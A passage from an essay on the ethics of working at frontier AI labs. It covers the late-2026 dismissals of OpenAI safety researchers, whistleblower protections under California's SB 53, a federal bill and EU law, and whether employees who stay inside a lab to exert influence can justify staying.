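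The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Each describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels. The company had itself assigned him to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help.
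- Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. He and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages.
- Wang says the reason she heard was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

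A spokeswoman told the Journal that Wang's access was not itself the problem, and that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. The reasons the researchers heard therefore seem incomplete, but that doesn't show that their opinions were the real reason. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. The disappearing messages might have settled the matter, though Korbak says using them is basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

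The dismissals can frighten other staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three, because colleagues don't know which conduct to avoid. In a letter quoted by Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". Suppose an employee with $2 million of unvested equity used to think that raising a concern carried a 1 percent chance of losing it, an expected cost of $20,000. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 10 percent, the expected cost rises to $200,000.

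Other departures from OpenAI have raised similar doubts. Sayidali and colleagues point out that in January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies doing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is closer to that of the three researchers. OpenAI dismissed him from its superalignment team in April 2024 for an alleged leak. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had reprimanded him for sending board members a memo about its weak defences against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that raising security concerns had led to his dismissal.

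Both disputes depend partly on whether a document is still sensitive after its author removes the secrets. But the employees wanted nearly opposite things, since Aschenbrenner thought OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely and the other three wanted outsiders to see more. If OpenAI was punishing dissent, it was probably reacting more to where the employees took their concerns than to any one opinion. Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment fund, so the dismissal did not ruin him, but a junior engineer on a visa could hardly count on recovering that well.

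### What the law covered in December 2026

Sayidali and colleagues note that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees, while protections for private employees mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. The table compares California's law SB 53, a federal bill written for AI companies, and the European Union's whistleblower directive.

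| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not yet law | In force, and extended to breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026 |
| Who | Staff responsible for managing critical safety risks; other employees only for breaches of law | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors and others with a work connection |
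| What | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of California's frontier AI law | Breach of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act |
| To whom | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company who can act | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
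| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees, on top of other legal remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Set by national law, with the employer having to justify the dismissal |

SB 53 forbids retaliation against covered staff who make protected reports, and it forbids contracts that stop them from doing so, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she does not have to be right. If a court orders the company to stop retaliating, the order stays in force while the company appeals, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

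Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that they must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly summaries of the reports to their officers and directors. A manager therefore can't lawfully keep a report from the board for long the way Groves kept Szilard's petition from Truman.

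The protection is narrow in other respects. Under the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A tester who found a flaw that might kill 20 people would not be protected for reporting it unless the lab was also breaking a law. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is also unclear who counts as responsible for critical safety risks. The alignment researcher probably does, but the training engineer may not, and the recruiter almost certainly doesn't. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to a committee paper from the California State Assembly.

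The federal bill, US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover the engineer, the recruiter and the contractors. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported. It was still pending in November. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce the protections.

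The bill's remedies may also be too small for people whom labs pay largely in shares. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose a lab unlawfully dismisses such an engineer and her case takes two years. She has lost about $1.1 million, ignoring anything she earns elsewhere. If the court counts only her salary as back pay and doubles it, she receives about $1.1 million and roughly breaks even. But if the shares have tripled in that time, she has lost about $2.2 million and recovers half. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity, because courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares. They also want it to protect visa holders, since it doesn't mention immigration status.

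The EU directive is the only one of the three to protect some disclosures to the public. A worker can go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general models, has run a channel for anonymous reports of AI Act breaches since November 2025. An employee in San Francisco can use it, but European rules against retaliation would probably do little to protect her job.

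### Dangers that break no law

Many of the dangers that worry lab employees come from lawful conduct, as the Right to Warn signatories complained in 2024. No American statute forbids a company from racing to build AI that improves itself, so an employee who reports this has no violation to cite. To be protected under SB 53, she must work in a safety role and report a danger that meets the law's catastrophic threshold. Most other state laws don't protect her, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception.

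The federal bill would narrow this gap, because the "substantial and specific danger" it covers need not be illegal or threaten 50 people. But an employee would have to show that her lab had failed to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues would delete this requirement. They argue that no comparable federal law has it, and that a lab could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. The word "specific" might also exclude a researcher who fears that the AI race will end badly, though it would cover a tester who reports that a particular model has broken out of its test environment.

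Another way to close the gap is to make dangerous conduct unlawful. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a worker who reports that her lab has ignored such a risk may be reporting a breach of the law. In September 2026, US senators were discussing a similar proposal that would let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If Congress created such a duty, an employee could report that her lab had broken it without showing how many people might die.

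Neither American text protects a warning to the public or to an outside expert. Neither would have covered Jacob Coxon's post or the OpenAI researchers' conversations with Greenblatt, whatever they told him. Balesni also discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. That is closer to a protected report, but arguing for an industry-wide agreement might legally count as ordinary policy advice.

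Staff at an outside evaluator may see that a lab has reported only its favourable test results, but Gitau and colleagues think the federal bill would leave them unprotected too, because the lab doesn't employ them.

### Whether Congress could override California

Several federal proposals would stop states from enforcing some of their AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would set federal rules on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, says it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The senators' proposal would also block states from enforcing laws on certain AI risks.

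Congress could weaken SB 53's whistleblower protections by overriding California's frontier AI rules, even if the override didn't mention whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who report either a catastrophic danger or a breach of those rules. If the rules were cancelled, there would be no breaches to report. Depending on the override's wording, covered staff might still be able to report catastrophic dangers, but most other employees would lose their main protection under SB 53.

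If Congress replaced the state rules with federal ones and passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, employees would probably gain, because breaking the new rules would violate federal law. They would do worst if Congress overrode the state laws and postponed the whistleblower bill.

That has become less likely since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state laws, though her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. President Trump has suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, so California's law may remain the main American protection for some time.

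### What the labs promise

A company can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, forbids retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and recognises the right to report to government agencies. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and a route to the board for complaints about the official in charge of it. Google DeepMind's staff come under its parent company's general code of conduct, which forbids retaliation against people who report violations.

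Anthropic's 2024 promise is the most specific about what happens when a complaint is about the person who would normally receive it. But it covers breaches of the company's own rules, so an employee who thinks the rules themselves are reckless would have no breach to report. OpenAI's policy is broader, though the October dismissals may have made its staff less willing to rely on it.

None of these policies generally protects an employee who takes her concerns to the press. Their rules on talking to outside safety researchers may matter more from day to day, since the three researchers' dispute with OpenAI was about this. The Journal reports that Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, and has told its own staff to share information with them, except on subjects such as model architectures. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules of this kind. But this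 rule would prevent an Anthropic employee with the concern Balesni raised at OpenAI from discussing the designs with METR.

### How protection weakens the excuse for silence

A man who can't swim stands on a pier with no lifebelt and watches someone drown. Nobody blames him. The council then installs a lifebelt, and the next time someone is drowning, he doesn't use it. He is now much more to blame, although he is no braver or stronger than before, but nobody would think the council should therefore remove the lifebelt.

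Whistleblower protection weakens an employee's excuses for staying silent. If she can tell California's Attorney General about a catastrophic danger at little risk, she can no longer say that speaking up would have ended her career. She also can't easily say that she didn't know her rights, because SB 53 requires her employer to give her written notice of them every year and have her acknowledge it.

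Legal protection weakens an employee's excuse for not reporting only for the kinds of report it covers. A law that protects reports to the Attorney General does little to make talking to a newspaper less risky. It may also weaken the case for going to a newspaper first, since the employee now has a safer way to reach someone who might act.

A legal right also reduces the employee's risk by less than it seems to on paper. She has to find a lawyer, wait months or years for a decision, and perhaps look for work in a small industry where people have heard about the case. She may get nothing if the lab had another plausible reason for dismissing her. To help employees, Gitau and colleagues propose a rule that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. California already has a similar rule for some complaints.

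These limits affect some employees far more than others. A senior safety researcher with savings and American citizenship has little excuse for not reporting a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General. A recruiter on a work visa, whom SB 53 may not cover, has almost as good an excuse for staying silent as she had before the law passed.

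## Whether staying to exert influence can be justified

An employee who can't afford to lose her job may keep it and try to make the lab safer from within. So may a colleague who could afford to leave tomorrow. Both are likely to reason like this:

1. The work will go on without me.
2. Whoever replaces me would care less about the danger.
3. I can change some of the lab's decisions.
4. I can change them more easily from inside than from outside.
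5. I will notice if any of this stops being true.

If all five conditions hold, leaving would make the world a little more dangerous, so she should stay. The fifth matters because the other four can be true when she joins and false three years later.

### Someone else would do it

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry and small children, and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will stay open and the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

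Someone who judges only by consequences would probably tell George to take the job. Williams thought George could rightly refuse, because each of us is "specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do". He also thought that a person who has to give up their deepest commitments whenever doing so would have better consequences has lost their integrity.

An AI researcher may have a better case for staying than George has for joining. George can help only by working less eagerly than his rival would, which means secretly cheating his employer. The researcher can do safety research openly and argue against a release.

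Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist much like George in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He separated the excuse that somebody else would do the work from the excuse that one person's part is too small to matter. He answered the second by imagining 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit does any villager noticeable harm, but the whole village goes hungry. The example doesn't refute the first excuse, because a bandit who stays at home saves each villager a bean only if nobody takes his place.

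A lab can usually refill one engineer's post within a few months, but it would struggle to refill 1,000 at once. The argument that a departing engineer would be replaced anyway may therefore hold for one engineer but fail when 1,000 stay because of it, since many of them are counting on the same applicants.

Labs may also use software to do a departing employee's work. By August 2026, AI agents in Anthropic's research teams were working 19 hours for every hour that a person worked, according to company figures in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that, according to the company's share prospectus, its Claude models wrote 90 percent of contributions to the codebase that September. An engineer could reasonably conclude that her code would get written without her. But according to the prospectus, the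 average engineer also contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If the agents still need experienced people to direct them, losing one of those people may slow the lab more than it used to. And if agents do take over her coding, nobody would raise her objections after she left, which strengthens the case for staying.

It is often plausible that an employee's replacement would care less about safety than she does, but this depends on how the lab recruits. Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. If that question selects for people who care about safety, her replacement may care about as much as she does. Even a replacement who cares less may do less harm, since a careless beginner can add less risk than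 a careful expert whose systems work the first time.

### How much influence would be enough

Suppose the training engineer's work over the next year would add 0.0010 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and a less experienced replacement's work would add 0.0009. If she stays, she will object to a planned release, and a successful objection would lower that chance by 0.05 percentage points.

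Staying adds 0.0001 percentage points of risk compared with leaving. A successful objection would remove 0.05 points, so hers needs a 0.2 percent chance of success to offset the added risk. If the lab would leave her post empty, staying adds the full 0.0010 points, and her objection needs a 2 percent chance.

Many employees would think they have a 2 percent chance of changing one decision. But this result depends mostly on the invented figure of 0.05 points for what a successful objection removes. If it removed only 0.001 points, she would need a 10 percent chance of success with a replacement waiting, and certainty of success if the post would stay empty.

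The calculation also assumes that she would have no influence after leaving. If she might achieve the same change from outside, perhaps by advising a regulator, she gives up that chance by staying, so the chance of success she needs inside rises by the same amount.

| Chance of winning the same change from outside | Chance she needs inside if the lab replaces her | Chance she needs inside if the post stays empty |
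|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 3% |
| 5% | 5.2% | 7% |

An employee who says "I might get this release delayed" has shown only that staying could do some good. She also has to compare that with the good she could do elsewhere. A senior researcher whose resignation would make headlines may have a much better chance of making a difference from outside than a junior engineer would, so she needs more influence inside the lab to justify staying. She needs still more if her replacement might make the same objection, because her staying would then add less.

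If the result is good, the engineer is justified in staying, but she may still be complicit. She can cite the 0.0009 points a replacement would have added as a reason for staying but, like the woman who lent tools to a burglar, she can't deduct them from the 0.0010 points her own work adds.

The justification also doesn't depend on whether her objection succeeds. If she had a 3 percent chance of succeeding and failed, she was still right to try, and her work still added 0.0010 points.

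### What staff can change

Employees at Anthropic have little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes a single share, held by the seven founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Employees get a special class of share that carries votes only on limited matters.

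Those limited matters may still be important. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. By his reading, employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so an engineer who has pledged none may have almost no say.

Few decisions about training or testing a model are likely to reach a shareholder vote, so an employee's influence depends mostly on persuasion. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has a "truth-seeking environment where the best argument wins" (quoted in Basu, *Inside IPO-bound Anthropic*), but this is weak evidence because any company would like to believe it of itself. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company decided to delay training a powerful new model over security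 concerns, which is better evidence that it will sometimes make a large sacrifice. It isn't clear whether staff objections brought about the delay or whether managers would have ordered it anyway after that summer's hacking incidents.

### When the most worried people leave

Schools illustrate Hirschman's worry that the most concerned members leave first. When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about teaching move their children to a private school. The state school then loses the people who would have complained most effectively, and it may decline faster than it would have with no private school nearby.

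Anthropic may have drawn critics away from OpenAI, as a private school can draw the most demanding parents away from a public one. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes 2025 research by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. The figures include all engineers and don't show why they moved. But if worried engineers were more likely to leave, OpenAI lost critics it needed.

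A few departures can leave too few objectors to change a lab's decision. Suppose 30 researchers at a lab are worried about a release, and the managers will reconsider only if at least 25 object. If the six most worried resign separately, the remaining 24 will not be enough. Each of the six may have assumed that one person made no difference, just as each of the 1,000 engineers did when deciding to stay. The risk of leaving too few objectors is a good reason to stay only if the 30 would actually object rather than keep their worries to themselves.

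Low turnover at a lab may be reassuring, because its critics are probably still there, but retention figures don't show why people stayed. SignalFire found that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Anthropic's early staff seem to have found something worth staying for, which could be the mission, their colleagues or their shares, though the gap with DeepMind is tiny.

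The figures also date from when the company was much smaller. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff by September 2026, according to thezvi. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) summarises a post in which the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that half of Anthropic's employees have been there for less than about nine months. If he is right, most of them have hardly had time to become disillusioned, and many may be waiting for shares to vest.

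Even an exact attrition rate for the whole company could hide the loss of most of its strongest critics. If 5 percent of 5,300 employees left in a year, 265 people would go, and they could include 40 of the 50 researchers who worried most.

### How staying changes the person who stays

James Thomson worked on East Asia policy at the State Department and the White House before leaving government in 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), an essay in The Atlantic, he tried to explain why so many officials who doubted the war neither stopped it nor resigned.

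One reason was what Thomson called the "domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time for his views. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good about having fought for what was right, and the others about having heard him out. The escalation continued, though Thomson allowed that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner.

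He called the other reason the "effectiveness trap". Officials kept quiet on the current issue so that people would still listen to them on a later one, which seemed likely to matter more. They also stayed in their jobs for much the same reason. An alignment researcher who lets a rushed release pass because she wants to save her influence for a more dangerous model may end up making the same choice about every model. By the time the dangerous one arrives, her managers may no longer expect her to object.

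Hirschman took up both ideas in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He added that once everybody knows the dissenter's role, they can predict and discount what he says. He also saw that the worse an organisation's conduct gets, the more its worried members may feel they have to stay on to prevent something worse. Yet he conceded that staying on could be useful in a state that might start a nuclear war, because someone sensible needs to be there when the crisis comes. That may require "a measure of spinelessness" among officials, though he thought governments already had too much of it.

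That concession is probably the best argument anyone has made for staying quietly at an AI lab. It works only if the spineless official acts courageously when it matters, after years of making a habit of not doing so.

Hannah Arendt distrusted the argument for staying to prevent something worse. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), she wrote that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". In her example, officials in Nazi Germany accepted one measure against the Jews after another because refusing to cooperate would supposedly have made things worse, until nothing worse was possible. AI researchers are not in the position of those officials, and many do work that would be admirable in a less dangerous field. But the process she describes can happen without a dictatorship. Someone who compares each new decision only with a slightly worse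 alternative can gradually accept something she would have refused if it had been proposed all at once.

The shares give an employee another reason to find the argument for staying convincing. According to Free Press Journal, Amodei has worried that large financial incentives could make it harder to keep staff who are committed to the mission. Suppose an engineer will receive $1 million in shares each year that she stays. Even if she lies to no one, the money could lead her to examine the arguments for leaving a little more critically than the arguments for staying.

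People who take their values seriously aren't immune, as Mrinank Sharma suggested in the resignation letter that Global News quotes.

### Anthropic's case and Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier is much like an employee's case for staying at Anthropic. The company argues that the race would go on without it, that its rivals would be less careful, and that having the best models lets a lab influence the others in a way it otherwise couldn't. A spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful lab can also succeed commercially. Anthropic's IPO prospectus suggests that the company is best placed to deal with the risk, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

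Critics deny that Anthropic is making anyone safer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on AI that improves itself.

Shaya Zarkesh gave a more sympathetic account of what had gone wrong. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and later led a research infrastructure team. He quit around August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that the company's founding premise was sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

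He gives the company a great deal of credit for setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and making the public more aware of the risks. He also credits its more recent decisions to let outside evaluators work inside the company, delay its next large training run and move many researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

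He objects that the founding premise, that Anthropic is the lab most likely to do good, can make almost any compromise that keeps it ahead look altruistic. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. It also removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. This looks like the gradual acceptance that Arendt described, though a defender could say that Anthropic changed its plans because its rivals had caught up.

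Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the AI race by advancing the frontier itself, by pressuring OpenAI and Google, and by helping Chinese developers, who train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, those customers probably include other labs that train their models on Claude's answers. Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic's harsh view of its competitors and of China has made cooperation harder.

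That view is convenient for Anthropic, because the less it trusts OpenAI, the more easily it can justify staying ahead. Zarkesh found it convenient too. As he saw other labs come to share Anthropic's concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that his own work was doing harm. He had doubts while he was at Anthropic, but he says he didn't see the full extent of his motivated reasoning until he left.

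If he is right, the fifth premise is the weakest, because the people who most need to notice a change are badly placed to see it. But someone who has left also has a reason to think leaving was right. Zarkesh spent the next three months in hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, who may have their own biases. His letter is one person's testimony, but it is more believable because he admits things that embarrass him.

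Zarkesh writes in the letter that Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better, provided that it questions some of the beliefs that got it there. He praises OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its models predict text, which labs normally guard closely and which could help them agree on a pace of development, but he warns that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits it. Thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals without AI that improves itself. If that is company policy, an employee has a very small chance of persuading Anthropic to slow down alone, but may have a reasonable chance of making it more willing to accept an agreement.

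Someone who stays at Anthropic because she believes it must stay ahead relies on two versions of the same argument, one about herself and one about the company. Both versions depend on assumptions about rivals and fail if those assumptions are wrong.

### The Rwandan refugee camps

Aid agencies faced a harder version of this choice in 1994, when their work in refugee camps in Zaire kept children alive but also sustained an army. That July, as the Rwandan genocide ended, hundreds of thousands of Hutus fled to Zaire within days. Cholera broke out in the camps and killed tens of thousands in a few weeks. Soldiers, militiamen and officials who had carried out the genocide had fled with the refugees. They took control of many camps, diverted food and other supplies, threatened those who wanted to go home, and prepared to invade Rwanda.

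The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières announced in November 1994 that it would withdraw from the refugee camps. Its Belgian and Dutch sections stayed until 1995, arguing that the refugees still needed doctors and that they could press for changes and report what they saw. The United Nations refugee agency and many others were still there in late 1996, when Rwandan forces and their allies attacked the camps and broke them up.

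Whether an agency could be replaced depended greatly on timing. If the French doctors had left in July, in the middle of the epidemic, many of their patients would have died. By November the worst was over and other agencies could treat the people who remained. Leaving was therefore less dangerous for the refugees, but it also took little away from the killers.

The agencies that stayed won some changes. In 1995 the refugee agency paid for Zairean troops to keep order, which made the camps safer. But the agencies' main demand was for somebody to separate the killers from the other refugees, and no government was willing to send an adequate force to do it. The French section's departure didn't achieve this either. An agency that had stayed only to win that change would have overestimated its influence, but one that stayed to treat the sick could still cite the patients it treated as a reason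 for staying.

A nurse in Goma had a reason to be there even if she never changed a decision, because she was treating patients. Most lab employees don't help people so directly, and a training engineer's work adds to the danger unless she changes a decision. An alignment researcher is more like the nurse if her method prevents accidents, and more like a supplier of the army if the lab uses it mainly to sell a more powerful model.

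The Belgian and Dutch sections show that people who stay can notice when their reasons for staying no longer hold. But staff in those sections could see armed men in the camps every day, and a lab employee may get no such reminder.

### Conditions for staying

An employee who wants to stay should first say which decisions she expects to change and by when, so that she can later check whether she was right. For example, she might predict that she will get the lab to let outsiders repeat its deception tests before the spring release, which she could check in May. "I make the place a bit saner" is too vague to ever be proved false.

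She should also write down, before she is under pressure, what would make her leave. Her limits might be a release without those tests, an order to hide a result from the board, or a second year in which the lab ignores every serious objection. Zarkesh describes a company that changed its position in stages. An employee who resets her limit at each stage will probably never reach it.

Someone outside the lab should keep a copy of her limits and ask her about them every few months. A colleague would have the same biases and perhaps a financial stake in the lab too. A friend who works in a hospital, for example, could do it, because the limits can be written as yes-or-no questions that she can answer without revealing how a model works. The friend can't check whether she is telling the truth, but will notice if she starts to explain why a limit no longer applies.

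Counting her failed objections would help her judge her influence. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she has real influence, so that 30 percent of her objections succeed, or that she has none. She objects once before each large training run, and the figures from the earlier calculation apply to each run. After eight failures in a row, she should put her chance of success next time at about 1.6 percent, which is too low to justify staying if the lab would leave her post empty. If the lab would replace her, she could stay until the fifteenth failure. She has to decide beforehand what counts as success, because small favours, such as the hearing George Ball always got, could otherwise keep her hopeful for years.

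The job she does while she tries also matters. If the engineer moves to a testing post that adds only 0.0002 percentage points and that nobody else would fill, she needs a 0.4 percent chance of success to justify staying, instead of 2 percent. However, she might lose some influence over the engineers.

Finally, she has to be able to leave. An employee with a year's savings can keep to her limits far more easily than one who has borrowed against her shares. Pledging the shares to charity would remove most of her personal stake in the share price, and at Anthropic it would apparently also give her more votes. She might still want the price to rise for the charity's sake, so the friend should ask about that too.
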